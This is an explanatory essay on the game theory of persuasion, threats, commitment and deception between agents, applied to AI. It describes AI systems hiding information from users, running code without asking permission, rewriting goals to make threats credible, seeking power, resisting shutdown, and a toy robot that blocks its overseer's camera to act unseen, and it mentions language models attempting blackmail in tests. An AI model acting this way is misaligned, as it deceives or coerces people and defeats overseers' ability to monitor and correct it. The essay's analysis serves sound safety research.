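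Inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones. Participants could hardly tell the difference. The share of false claims was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's model, the judge knows exactly how much each piece of evidence is worth, which limits what a persuader can gain. A persuader whose audience can't tell true claims from false ones doesn't face that limit and may gain more than is possible in the model.

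The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence.

Most of the effects faded. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to one too small to detect. Neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision. The human persuaders were paid volunteers talking to strangers by text, so experienced salespeople, or people the audience already knows and trusts, might do better against an AI.

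The study measures how capable persuaders are, but it can't show how the value of persuasion varies with goal divergence. Every persuader had a fixed goal, to raise agreement or donations, and Hackenburg and colleagues did not vary how closely that goal matched the participants' interests. The AI's lead was larger among people who initially agreed less with the position, at 8.7 points for those at the 25th percentile of initial agreement and 3.7 for those at the 75th. This difference is weak evidence about goal divergence, because people who already agree have less room to move, and two people can disagree about a policy while wanting the same results from it.

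## Threats and the need for some common interest

A threat attaches a penalty to refusal, and Schelling pointed out that the threatener would normally rather not carry out the penalty. Workers who threaten to strike, for example, will lose wages if they do. If the threatener would gain from the act anyway, announcing it is a warning rather than a threat.

Punishing a target after it has refused cannot change its answer and leaves the threatener worse off. A target that thinks ahead will therefore ignore a threat unless the threatener is committed to carrying it out. A threat also includes a promise not to punish the target if it gives in. If a blackmailer is going to publish the photographs whatever happens, the target has no reason to pay.

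### A model of a threat

A simple threat involves four quantities:

- g, what the concession is worth to the threatener
- k, what the concession costs the target
- h, what the punishment costs the target
- e, what the punishment costs the threatener.

A target who believes the threat gives in if h is greater than k. The threatener's gain, g, doesn't affect that decision.

Suppose North is the better fund and the client is about to buy it. The adviser on commission threatens to keep the client's tax papers unless the client buys South, which would cost the client $6,000 and earn the adviser $200. Losing the papers would cost the client $7,000 in fines, so a client who believes the threat buys South and loses $30 for every dollar the adviser gains. But keeping the papers would gain the adviser nothing and lead to a complaint that costs him $500, so the client may doubt the threat and buy North.

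If the adviser had the bookmaker's contract and also pocketed whatever the client lost over the papers, the game would be constant-sum, with g equal to k and e equal to −h. Keeping the papers would earn him $7,000 and the sale of South only $6,000, so he would rather punish the client than accept the concession. If the papers were worth only $5,000 to the client, he would prefer the sale, but the client would refuse. In a constant-sum game, the threatener prefers the concession only when k is greater than h, which is exactly when the target prefers the punishment, so no threat can work.

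At the other end of the range, an adviser who shares the client's interests wants the client to buy North, and the client does so without any pressure.

To see what happens in between, suppose the adviser on commission also cares about the client's money, or enjoys seeing the client lose it. In this table, the first column is what an extra dollar for the client is worth to him:

| Worth of client's dollar | Concession, g | Cost of punishing, e | Result |
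|---|---|---|---|
| 5 cents | −$100 | $850 | He doesn't want the concession |
| 2 cents | $80 | $640 | Threat pays if chance of refusal is below 11% |
| Nothing | $200 | $500 | Threat pays if chance of refusal is below 29% |
| −5 cents | $500 | $150 | Threat pays if chance of refusal is below 77% |
| −20 cents | $1,400 | −$900 | He would punish anyway, so he must promise not to |
| −80 cents | $5,000 | −$5,100 | He prefers punishing to the concession |

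The percentages come from comparing the adviser's gain, g, if the client gives in with his cost, e, if the client refuses. If the chance of refusal is q, a binding threat is worth making when (1 − q)g is greater than qe, or when q is below g/(g + e). The less friendly the adviser, the higher the risk of refusal he can accept. But once he enjoys the client's losses enough to punish for pleasure, the client has no reason to give in unless the adviser can bind himself to stop. If the adviser values a dollar lost by the client at more than 70 cents, no bargain is possible.

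A little goodwill is enough to prevent the original threat. The adviser stops wanting the client to buy South once he values the client's dollar at more than 3⅓ cents, because buying South costs the client far more than it earns the adviser. The same goodwill would not protect the client from a demand for cash. The adviser gains whatever cash the client loses, so he would want it unless he valued the client's dollar as highly as his own. If he valued it at 50 cents and demanded just under $7,000, g would be about $3,500 and e would be $4,000, and the threat would be worth making if the chance of refusal was below about 47%. Agents with fairly similar goals can therefore still have a use for threats if both want a resource that one can give the other.

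Schelling also discussed threats that leave something to chance. If losing the papers would cost the client $60,000, the adviser only has to commit to a little more than a 10% chance of keeping them. If the client refuses, the adviser's expected cost is then about $50 instead of $500. An agent can similarly threaten a risk of disaster when threatening certain disaster would be out of proportion to the demand.

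### What commitment is worth

Threats fail in two-player constant-sum games because of a more general result, the minimax theorem. Leonardos and Melolidakis (2016), in *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games*, trace it to two versions of a game that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern compared. In one, the first player commits to a strategy, and the second player sees the strategy, but not the outcome of any coin toss in it, before choosing. In the other, the order is reversed. In a zero-sum game, each player can guarantee the same average payoff in both versions, so commitment adds nothing. In matching pennies, for example, committing to a fair coin toss wins half the time, as in equilibrium, but committing to heads always loses.

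The theorem applies to two players. When two teams have opposed interests, the order of commitment can matter, but *The duality gap for two-team zero-sum games* (2019) finds that the team that commits last has the advantage.

Leonardos and Melolidakis show that commitment also adds nothing in weakly unilaterally competitive games, where a player who gains by changing strategy never helps the other player by doing so. The prisoner's dilemma is one of these games, even though both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. A player who commits to cooperating gets 0, because the other defects, and one who commits to defecting gets 1, as in equilibrium. But a player who moves second and commits in advance to copying the first player's move gets 3, because the first player then does best by cooperating. So besides some common interest, a threat requires that the threatener respond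 to what the target does, and that the target know in advance how the threatener will respond.

*On the Value of Commitment* (Letchford, Korzhyk and Conitzer, 2014) measures the gain from commitment as the ratio of a player's payoff with commitment to the same player's payoff without it. *Computational Aspects of Stackelberg Games* (Letchford, 2013) calculates the largest possible ratio in several classes of games. In routing games, drivers want to minimise delay, so the ratio compares delays instead of payoffs. The first row below follows from the minimax theorem.

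| Class of game | Largest possible ratio |
|---|---|
| Two-player constant-sum games | 1 (no gain) |
| Two players with two options each | Unlimited |
| Games played in turns, with every move visible | Unlimited |
| A guard and an attacker choosing between two targets | Unlimited |
| Routing with n drivers, delay proportional to traffic | n |
| Routing with n drivers, delay proportional to traffic squared | n² |

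In Letchford's example of a game played in turns, with particular numbers filled in, player B can choose an outcome that gives both players 0.99, or take 1 and leave A with 0.01. A can then accept the 0.01 or retaliate, which reduces A to 0 and B to 0.49. Without commitment, A would accept, so B takes 1. If A has committed to retaliate, the threat leads B to choose 0.99 for both, and A's payoff is 99 times as large. In the threat model, k is only 0.01 and h is 0.51. The threat is valuable because A gains a lot from the concession and B loses little by making it, so a large gain from coercion doesn't require a deep conflict.

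In routing games, the gain from committing to a route is limited because a driver can never do better than having the roads empty, or worse than sharing the best route with everyone else. With two drivers, one can nearly halve her delay by committing to a slightly longer route that includes a road the other was going to use, so that the other goes a different way.

These ratios are worst cases, and some are enormous mainly because the player gets almost nothing without commitment. They also include the benefits of promises, so a high value of commitment doesn't prove that threats are useful. In a game from Conitzer (2016), *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment*, one player gets 2 in equilibrium, but gets 6 by committing to a move that lowers her own payoff by 1 and gives the other player a reason to cooperate. Committing to make that move half the time gets her 6.5.

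Commitment also has to be visible. *Commitment and Observability in Games* (1995) finds that, when neither player randomizes, even slight noise in observing the first move removes the advantage of moving first. If the second player is sure what the first player will do, she puts any surprising observation down to error and ignores it. The first player can then do something else without changing her response, so the commitment fails.

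Conitzer studies a defender who builds a reputation when outsiders can tell only some of her actions apart. He constructs games in which hiding the difference between just two actions destroys nearly all the value of commitment. In randomly generated games, however, the defender gets most of that value even if outsiders can distinguish only two groups of actions. A threatener may therefore not need to be fully transparent, although results from random games may not hold in real ones.

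### Why agents carry out threats that hurt both sides

If the target believes a threat and h exceeds k, the target gives in and is not punished. Yet strikes and wars still happen. The political scientist James Fearon asked why in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995).

Suppose two states, A and B, dispute territory worth 100. A has a 60% chance of winning a war, and each side would lose 10 by fighting, whoever won. On average, A would gain 50 from war and B would gain 30, so both would prefer any division that gives A between 50 and 70. Their common interest is in avoiding the combined loss of 20. Fearon argued that rational states can fail to agree on such a division for two main reasons.

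One is private information that each side has a motive to misrepresent. Suppose there is a 60% chance that war would cost B 30 instead of 10, and only B knows which. A can demand 70, which B will always accept, or 90, which only the weaker B, with the higher cost of war, will accept. The larger demand gives A 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 50 = 74 on average, so A makes it and there is a 40% chance of war. The stronger B can't prevent the war by saying that it is strong, because the weaker B would say the same. The same problem makes cheap talk uninformative.

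The other reason is that a state may be unable to commit to a bargain. Suppose A has a 30% chance of winning now but will have an 80% chance next year. If they fight now, B gets 60 on average and A gets 20. Both would be better off if B kept 65 and A took 35. But next year A could demand a new division and push B down to 10, which is all B could then expect from war. If A can't commit not to do this, B attacks while it still has the advantage, unless what it would earn from the territory in the meantime makes waiting worthwhile.

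Fearon considered a third possibility, that the disputed thing can't be divided, but thought it less convincing because states can usually add payments or link the dispute to other issues.

The same problems could lead AI systems into conflicts that none of them wants. They might be able to solve these problems better than states can, for example by letting others inspect their code or by making verifiable commitments. But adopting such methods might be risky for a system competing for an early advantage, and checking a complicated program may take too much computation. These methods also wouldn't be enough to prevent conflict with systems that value it for its own sake, like the adviser who would rather punish the client than make the sale.

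### Changing one's own goals

In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) argue that a highly capable AI might rewrite its own goals to make its threats and promises believable. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. If intelligent agents change their goals for strategic reasons, intelligence and goals are no longer independent in every environment.

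Miller and colleagues give three conditions for an AI to change its goals in this way. It must expect the change to serve its old goals, it must care how other agents treat it, and those agents must be able to observe its goals at least partly. An AI far more powerful than everyone else would not care how others treat it, so it would have no reason to change.

In the tax-papers example, suppose the adviser could make himself suffer the equivalent of a $600 loss whenever he failed to carry out a threat. Punishing the client would cost him only $500, so his threat would be credible. The client could protect himself by coming to hate giving in so much that it felt like losing another $2,000. Yielding would then cost him the equivalent of $8,000, which is more than the punishment would, so an adviser who knew this would not make the threat. If each changed without knowing that the other had,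 the client would refuse, the adviser would keep the papers, and both would lose.

Miller and colleagues use a simpler case in which two agents must agree on how to split $100 or get nothing. An agent that would suffer enormously from receiving less than $80 can expect the other agent to settle for $20. If both have such goals, both get nothing.

The danger is greatest when the agents must choose at the same time whether to commit. Suppose two flexible agents split $100 equally, a flexible agent facing a committed one accepts $20 and leaves it $80, and two committed agents get nothing. If each commits with probability x, committing earns 80(1 − x) on average and staying flexible earns 20x + 50(1 − x). The two are equal when x is 0.6. Both agents then commit at once 36% of the time, and each averages $32 instead of the $50 they would get if neither could commit. There are also equilibria in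 which one agent always commits and the other always yields, so an agent that can commit first gains $30 over the equal split.

Promises to pay can cause similar problems. *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) describes an earlier result by Jackson and Wilkie that when players can all simultaneously commit to payments that depend on the outcome, they can end up in inefficient equilibria even if the original game had an efficient one.

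An AI could also adopt goals that make threatening it useless. But Miller and colleagues admit that blackmail is hard to define. An AI that refused every demand backed by a penalty might also refuse to pay $3.95 for a coffee, because the barista withholds the coffee until it pays. An AI would also want to still be able to pay some enemies to become allies.

Goal changes can also reduce divergence. Miller and colleagues describe an AI that at first wants only paperclips, then gives equal weight to its programmers' desires because it expects them to switch it off otherwise. If the change is real, the AI no longer has the same reason to betray them later. But the AI would do even better by its original goals if it only pretended to change, or if it changed but hid a program that would later change it back. Other agents know this and would look for evidence that is hard to fake.

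Language models have attempted blackmail in tests, but this argument concerns hypothetical systems with much more control over their own goals. It also assumes that other agents can read those goals reliably. If they can't, an AI that rewrote its goals to support a threat would take on the threat's disadvantages without gaining any influence.

### The trucking experiment

In 1960 the psychologists Morton Deutsch and Robert Krauss published an experiment on what happens when people can threaten each other. Two players each ran an imaginary trucking company, Acme or Bolt. A player earned 60 cents for each completed trip, minus one cent for every second it took. The shortest route included a stretch of one-lane road that the two had to cross in opposite directions. Each player had a longer route of her own, but she lost at least 10 cents a trip by taking it. The players therefore had a common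 interest in taking turns on the short road and a conflict over who would go first.

Some pairs had no way to threaten each other. In other pairs, Acme controlled a gate that could block Bolt on the short road, and in a third group each player had a gate. Over 20 trips, the average results were as follows, rounded to the nearest cent:

| | Acme | Bolt | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gates | $1.22 | $0.81 | $2.03 |
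| Only Acme has a gate | −$1.19 | −$2.87 | −$4.06 |
| Both have gates | −$4.07 | −$4.69 | −$8.75 |

When only Acme had a gate, she did better than Bolt but worse than when neither had one. Bolt lost more when both had gates than when only Acme did, so being able to retaliate didn't protect her. Deutsch and Krauss thought that people who face a threat resist to save face, and that using threats makes both sides more competitive. In the model, losing face makes giving in worse for the target, which raises k and can make the target refuse a demand that would otherwise be easy to accept.

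Closing a gate delayed the other player at once, so it was a punishment as well as a threat. Harold Kelley and others therefore objected that the experiment couldn't separate the effect of threatening from the effect of obstruction. In 1966 Shomer, Davis and Kelley used a version in which players could signal a threat without immediately carrying it out. Having threats available did not do the same damage, and some pairs used the signals to coordinate.

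The players were also competing for imaginary money, so blocking the other truck may have been more fun than earning a few pretend cents. Philip Gallo (1966) compared real and imaginary payments in a similar game. Pairs playing for real money cooperated much more and generally made a profit, while those playing for imaginary money did badly. This difference is a serious problem for the original result, because players who mainly want to beat each other are in something close to a constant-sum game, whatever the listed payoffs are. The original experiment shows that having the means to threaten can hurt a player, but it is weak evidence that this usually happens when the stakes are real.

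## Conflict between agents with the same or unrelated goals

In the cases so far, lies, threats and selective evidence were useful mainly because two agents wanted different things. But agents with the same goals can still have reason to mislead or disobey each other if they know different things, and agents with unrelated goals can become rivals if they need the same means.

### Hiding information from someone with the same goals

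An adviser who earns a tenth of whatever the client earns never gains by lying, but only because he can tell the client which fund is better. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) studied assistants that can't always say what they know in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*. In an assistance game, a human and an AI assistant receive the same payoff, but at first only the human knows what that payoff rewards. In the paper's version, each may also see only part of the situation.

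In one example, a user wants to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running programs on graphics processors. She asks her computer which of ten versions are available and installs one from the list. Only some of them work with her other software. An assistant can see which ones do, but she can't. Both get a payoff of 1 if the version she installs works and 0 if it doesn't. The assistant can't talk to her, but it can remove versions from the list before she sees it.

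Suppose six versions are available and two of them work. A person given the full list has to guess, and succeeds one time in three. If the assistant removes the four that don't work, she succeeds every time, even if she takes the list at face value. The best assistant therefore hides true information from her, even though it shares her goals completely.

This seems to contradict a standard result in decision theory, that extra information never hurts an agent who chooses well. Emmons and colleagues resolve this by looking at the assistant's whole policy, or strategy. A user who knows the policy can tell from the shortened list which versions work, but she could not have told this from the full list. They prove that every such game has an optimal pair of policies in which the assistant's policy, taken as a whole, does not interfere with what the human can learn.

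They avoid the word "deception" because a human who knows the assistant's policy can still form accurate beliefs. A user who doesn't know it may wrongly think only two versions are available. But this isn't deception under the definition used here, because she would install the same version if she knew about the others, so the assistant gains nothing from her mistake.

In another of their examples, an assistant deceives a user who has to choose between two machines for a computing job. She cares a lot whether a machine specialises in graphics or ordinary processing, and a little about which company made its processor. Both machines are of the ordinary kind, but the assistant makes one look like a graphics machine. Her choice reveals which kind she prefers, and the assistant uses this when it later chooses a machine for her.

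Suppose the right kind of machine is worth 10 points to her and the right manufacturer 1. The trick loses her half a point on average, because she can no longer choose by manufacturer. But it raises the assistant's chance of picking the right kind later from one-half to certainty, which is worth 5 points. She and the assistant gain equally, and they do so because she believed something false. The assistant would have no reason to trick her if she could tell it her preferences, or if the two had agreed on a code for expressing them through her choices, but Emmons and colleagues think people are unlikely to follow such a code.

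Human error provides a further reason to hide information. Suppose a user must choose between two settings for a command. The worse one is worth 0 and the better one is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. A long manual would give her the exact values, while a short summary would say only which setting is better. Emmons and colleagues assume that people make more mistakes when the options are closer in value, according to a standard formula called Boltzmann rationality. With one typical value for the formula's accuracy parameter, the results are:

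| What she reads | Chance of choosing correctly | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Summary (the better setting is worth 4 on average) | 98% | 3.93 |
| Manual, when the better setting is worth 1 | 73% | 0.73 |
| Manual, when the better setting is worth 7 | 99.9% | 6.99 |

The manual averages 3.86, slightly less than the summary, so the assistant does better to withhold the manual, even though neither party knows anything that the other doesn't. The gain is small and depends on the assumption about how people make mistakes.

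An assistant can also hide too much information. Emmons and colleagues simulated a choice among five products, each worth the sum of two qualities. The human saw one quality of every product, while the assistant saw the other quality of some products and could hide any product. When the assistant knew nothing extra, each hidden product lowered the average payoff. Hiding products helped more as the assistant knew more, but hiding too many wasted what the human knew. When the human chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding four of the five products, in effect choosing for her.

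A person who catches an assistant hiding information can't conclude from this that its goals differ from hers. Emmons and colleagues suggest that designers could make assistants disclose when they hide something and let users override it. If an assistant hides information only because it knows something the human doesn't, unlimited messages that took no time or effort would also remove the need to hide anything. Emmons and colleagues still expect assistants to hide some information in practice, because reading messages takes time and people sometimes misunderstand them.

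### Refusing to ask for permission

In the original off-switch game, the human knows everything the AI knows, and an AI that shares her goals always lets her decide whether to switch it off. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) changes only what each side knows.

In their main example, a user asks an AI to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, with equal probability, and only she knows which. The AI obtains some code, which is equally likely to be legacy code written for version 1.0 or modern code written for version 2.0, and only the AI knows which. It can run the code, ask her for permission or drop the task, which is worth 0. Otherwise both get the same payoff from this table:

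| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the AI always asks, she has to decide without knowing which code it has. On version 1.0, running the code is worth (3 − 5)/2 = −1 on average, so she refuses. On version 2.0, it is worth (−1 + 5)/2 = 2, so she agrees. The overall average is 1.

The AI can do better by running legacy code without permission and asking only about modern code. Legacy code then yields an average of (3 − 1)/2 = 1. With modern code, she refuses on version 1.0 and agrees on version 2.0, for an average of 5/2 = 2.5. The overall average is 1.75, and no other pair of policies does as well. So an AI that shares her goals bypasses her half the time, although she is perfectly rational and there is no penalty for asking. If the AI could tell her which code it had, she would run it exactly when it suited her computer. The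 average would then rise to 2, and the AI could always ask.

Garber and colleagues prove that the AI can always defer if the human knows everything it knows, and never needs to defer if it knows everything she knows. Between these extremes, giving the human more information can make the AI defer less. They show this with a variant in which the operating system is version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, and the AI's code is one of two types, A or B:

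| | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | 3 |
| Version 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

When the user can see only the first digit of the version number, the AI always asks, and the average payoff is 1. When she can see the whole number, the AI runs code A without asking and consults her only about code B, and the average rises to 4/3. She can infer from being asked that the code is type B, so she can refuse on version 1.0 and agree on the others.

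Giving the AI less information can also make it ask less. So can giving it more possible messages to send, as long as it still can't send everything it knows. In some of the games studied, adding one possible message makes an AI that always asked almost never ask.

These results assume that payoffs are identical, there is a single round, the human is rational and asking her doesn't reduce the payoffs. Garber and colleagues don't know how often such games occur in real life. They also argue that it can be objectionable for an AI to bypass a person even for her own benefit, because the payoffs in a model may leave out part of what she cares about. In the file example, for instance, her payoff doesn't include any wish to decide what runs on her own computer.

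### Lies that benefit both sides

In *White Lies*, Erat and Gneezy (2012) tested whether people will tell what they call a Pareto white lie, which helps both the liar and the listener. They distinguish it from an altruistic white lie, which helps the listener but leaves the liar worse off.

In the experiment, a sender learned that a die had landed on 2 and sent a message naming a number from 1 to 6. A receiver who knew neither the roll nor the payoffs then picked a number. Each player got $20 if the receiver picked 2 and $30 otherwise. If the receiver follows the message, a lie earns each player $10 more than the truth, even though their payoffs are identical. The lie is useful only because the message has to name a number, so the sender can't write "pick anything except 2."

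Yet 35% of senders told the truth. Erat and Gneezy concluded that many people dislike lying regardless of its results. Vanberg, in *Who never tells a lie?*, pointed out that this conclusion assumes the senders expected receivers to believe them. If the receiver follows the message with probability p, the truth leads to the bad outcome with probability p. A lie leads to it with probability (1 − p)/5, because a receiver who rejects the named number may pick the true one from the other five. The truth is therefore the more profitable message if p is below one-sixth.

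Vanberg repeated the experiment in Heidelberg with 106 senders and asked them afterwards what they had expected. This time 32 of them (30%) told the truth. But 24 of these 32 expected the receiver to pick a different number, and 19 of the 24 said they had chosen the message to earn as much as possible, so they were trying to mislead the receiver by telling the truth. Vanberg estimates that between 6% and 16% of senders may have had a pure dislike of lying, but the estimate is rough because senders were not paid for accurate answers.

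In one experiment, Vanberg put 36 people in fixed pairs for eight rounds and told both partners that they would always earn the same amount. Only the sender knew whether a right or a wrong guess by the receiver would earn more, and senders expected receivers to follow their message more than nine times in ten. Senders told the truth in all 72 cases where a right guess paid more and lied in all 72 cases where a wrong guess paid more. Another experiment with 40 people, in which receivers could say beforehand whether they would follow the message, produced the same pattern.

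The result may not extend to lies told to someone outside the pair. Vanberg cites a study by Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi, who estimated that 39% of people honestly reported a private die roll even though a higher number would have earned them more. People in that study may have felt that lying would cheat the experimenter. But Vanberg's experiments are good evidence that a dislike of lying does little to stop partners with the same interests from lying to each other when it is useful.

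### Unrelated goals on a grid

In *Instrumental convergence*, Harris and Suo (2022) ran computer experiments on agents with unrelated goals. Two agents, H for a human and A for a powerful AI, move around a grid and collect a reward at every step. The experiments measure how good each position is for an agent across a wide range of possible goals.

The measure is called POWER. For a position s, it is

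POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V(s) − R(s)]

where R(s) is the agent's reward at s, V(s) is the total reward it can expect from s onward, and γ, between 0 and 1, is how much it values each step relative to the one before. The average runs over many randomly drawn goals. Subtracting R(s) leaves only future rewards, and the factor in front turns their total into a weighted average per step. An agent that looks one step ahead and can move to n positions, each with a reward drawn evenly from 0 to 1, has a POWER of n/(n + 1). Having more options thus raises POWER, though each extra option adds less.

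With two agents, the procedure is as follows:

1. Draw a set of rewards for each agent, with a chosen correlation between them.
2. Let H learn the best way to act while A moves at random, as if no AI existed yet.
3. Freeze H's policy, and let A learn the best way to act against it.
4. Calculate each agent's POWER at every combination of positions, using these policies.

H's policy was best before the AI arrived but may no longer be. The arrangement represents an AI that learns so much faster than people that they seem not to learn at all.

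Harris and Suo then compare the correlation between the agents' rewards with the correlation between their POWER across all combinations of positions. On a 3-by-3 grid with identical rewards, both correlations are 1. In this case H benefits from A's freedom of movement, and does slightly better when A is in the centre and H is in a corner (0.921) than when their positions are reversed (0.914).

When the rewards are independent, the POWER correlation falls to about −0.5. Positions that are good for one agent tend to be bad for the other, and H does worst when A has the most options. Harris and Suo call this instrumental misalignment by default.

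In intermediate cases, the two agents had identical rewards in some of the random draws and independent rewards in the rest. The POWER correlation rose above zero once about a fifth of the draws were identical, a reward correlation of about 0.2. A slight similarity of goals was therefore not enough to remove the rivalry on this grid. A different method of mixing the draws could give a different threshold.

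### Why unrelated goals led to rivalry

At this stage the agents could pass through each other, so neither could block the other. The rivalry arose because the rewards depended on both agents' positions, so each time A moved, H's possible rewards changed.

Suppose H looks one step ahead and can move to either of two cells. If A can't move, H takes the larger of two random rewards, which averages 0.67. If A can also move to either of two cells, each of H's choices can lead to two rewards, depending on where A goes. H expects A to move at random, so it can only pick the choice with the better average, and its expected reward falls to 0.62. A's movement makes the results of H's choices harder to control, even though A isn't trying to hurt H. H's movement doesn't reduce A's reward in the same way, because A knows H's policy and can predict its moves. This is why A's POWER hardly depended on H's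 position.

If each agent had cared only about its own position, neither would have affected the other, and the POWER correlation would have been zero. The agents' goals were unrelated only in the sense that knowing one agent's rewards didn't help predict the other's. Each agent still cared strongly about the other's position. The experiment therefore shows that agents with unrelated goals can be rivals when each agent's rewards depend on what the other does, but not that they generally will be.

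Harris and Suo also used a larger maze with 31 open cells, where they could vary how far ahead the agents looked and forbid them to occupy the same cell. All the goals in the maze were independent, and the POWER correlations were:

| | Agents can share a cell | Agents cannot share a cell |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted (γ = 0.1) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| Far-sighted (γ = 0.99) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

The same physical rule can create a common interest or a conflict, depending on how far ahead the agents plan. Forbidding agents to share a cell weakened the rivalry between short-sighted agents, because each had fewer options when the other stood next to it, so both did better by keeping apart. The rule worsened the rivalry between far-sighted agents, because A's POWER was highest where it could trap H in the maze's dead-end corridor. Harris and Suo noticed that this advantage appeared fairly suddenly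 once γ rose above 0.9, although they did not publish the data.

They describe their results as examples of what can happen rather than a systematic study. They drew all rewards evenly from 0 to 1, whereas valuable outcomes in real life are often rare. The AI, A, was dominant by design because H could never adapt to it. They also accept that their method is of little use for studying imperfect information, because A learned against a policy it could observe fully, while H learned as if A did not exist. The agents could not send messages or make threats, so the experiments are evidence about the motive for influencing another agent, not about how well any kind of influence works.

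### Whether power is useful for most goals

Harris and Suo adapted POWER from work by Alex Turner and colleagues on single agents. Turner and colleagues proved that, in environments with certain symmetries, keeping more options open is the best policy for most of the goals an agent could have. Suppose accepting shutdown leads an agent to one outcome, while staying on lets it choose among nine others. If each of the ten outcomes is equally likely to be the one it most wants, staying on is better nine times in ten.

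The philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025) finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for a wide range of goals, but doubts that it has much predictive value. One can't always rank an agent's options by power without knowing something about its goals. For example, becoming a judge lets an agent do some things that becoming rich doesn't, and vice versa, so neither option gives more power for every purpose. Tarsney thinks the claim has more predictive value for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, which would serve almost any goal.

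David Thorstad (2026), another philosopher, is more sceptical and argues that theorems about power-seeking do not establish that AI systems would try to disempower humanity. In these theorems, "most goals" means most of the goals one could write down, but developers don't pick an AI's goals at random from that list, and training might favour the one goal in ten for which shutdown is best. An agent can also keep its own options open without reducing anybody else's.

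Harris and Suo's experiments address the second difficulty but don't resolve it. Their AI's options did reduce the human's, but in a world where each agent's rewards depended on the other's position. Whether an AI with unrelated goals would gain from limiting people's options depends on what it needs and whether people need the same thing.

### Scarce and plentiful means

Suppose a hospital and a film studio share a computing cluster. Neither cares about the other's work. Each can use up to 60 hours a week and values each hour at $50. If the cluster runs for 120 hours a week, both get all the time they want, and neither gains by influencing the other. If it runs for only 100 hours and they split the time equally, each wants ten more hours.

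Deception, persuasion and coercion are all useful now. The studio could gain $500 by falsely telling the hospital that ten of its hours clash with scheduled repairs. It could try to get the same hours by showing the hospital only the reports that make the studio's work look urgent. Or it could threaten to crash the cluster for a week. The hospital would lose $500 by giving in and $2,500 by refusing, and the studio would lose $2,500 by carrying out the threat. By the earlier rule for threats, a binding threat is worth making if the chance of refusal is below 500/(500 + 2,500), or about 17%.

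Dividing the 100 hours is a constant-sum game, but the threat can work because both agents want the cluster to keep running. Two agents with unrelated goals can therefore be in a mixed-motive game just because they depend on the same equipment.

Trade can reduce what the hospital and the studio stand to gain from conflict. If either can rent extra time elsewhere for $5 an hour, ten of the hospital's hours are worth only $50 to the studio, the cost of replacing them. A lie with an expected penalty of $100 would then no longer be worth telling. The two can also trade with each other. If the hospital values its last ten hours at only $20 each and the studio values them at $50, the hospital can sell them for $35 each, and each side gains $150. They still have reason to bluff about the price, but the studio no longer has to trick or threaten the hospital to get the hours.

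Abundant resources don't remove the conflict with an agent that can always use more, such as the matter-converting AI in Arbital's example. However large the cluster is, such an agent loses every hour of cluster time that the hospital uses.

Two agents with identical goals would have no reason to compete for resources if each trusted the other to use them well. But they may not know that their goals are identical. Two builders who want to build the same house might each hoard timber if neither can tell what the other intends to build, and each could then find it useful to lie to or threaten the other.

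## How much misalignment gives an AI reason to deceive its overseers

A client who distrusts an adviser can ignore the advice. The people who oversee an AI can also retrain it, restrict it or switch it off, so an AI with the wrong goals may have something to hide. The argument that it would deceive them has four premises:

1. The AI's goals differ from its overseers' goals.
2. The overseers would correct the AI if they knew.
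3. Correction would cost the AI something by the standard of its present goals.
4. Deception is likely enough to work to be worth the risk.

Apollo Research's *Understanding strategic deception and deceptive alignment* (2023) calls an AI deceptively aligned if it has misaligned goals and uses deception to achieve them. Such an AI behaves well when it thinks its designers are watching and pursues its own goals when it thinks they aren't. In one example, an AI's goals overlap with its designers' by 80%, and it is truthful in those cases but consistently deceives them in the other 20%. The example assumes that a 20% difference is enough. The premises don't set a minimum, but each can fail, and some are more likely to fail when the difference is small.

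### Armstrong's robot

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, built all four premises into a simple world in *A toy model of the control problem* (2015). A robot can push six boxes around a grid with a hole in one corner. The goal of its overseer, a simple program, is to have exactly one box in the hole. The overseer monitors the bottom row through a camera and switches the robot off as soon as the camera shows a box going in.

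Suppose the robot earns a point for every box it pushes into the hole. If it pushes one straight in, the overseer switches it off and it earns 1 point. If it first parks a box in front of the camera, it can push the others in unseen, then push in the box blocking the view, and earn 6 points. The robot and its overseer both want the first box in the hole, but the robot earns six times as many points by hiding what it does next.

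In another version, the designers do reward the robot for a single box, but each box in the hole has only a 99% chance of triggering the reward. One box is then worth 0.99 points on average, two are worth 0.9999, and six are worth almost exactly 1. The robot still gains by blocking the camera, but by less than 0.01 points. It also loses a tiny amount for every move, so a plan that took 50 extra moves would be worthwhile only if the penalty per move were less than 0.0002 points. A very small divergence is enough here because the robot loses almost nothing by deceiving.

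In *Toy model of the AI control problem animated version*, Armstrong kept the robot's goal fixed and varied how far ahead it could plan. At a planning depth of 6, it pushed one box into the hole and the overseer switched it off. At 17, it blocked the camera and delivered two boxes, and at 20 it delivered them all. The robot's goal differed from the overseer's by the same amount each time, so an overseer who saw honest behaviour at depth 6 would have learned nothing about that difference. A robot that can't plan could also learn to block the camera by trial and error, and *DQN agent in toy control problem* implements the model with a learning agent. One reader objected that somebody would probably notice the robot learning to misbehave before it had perfected the plan.

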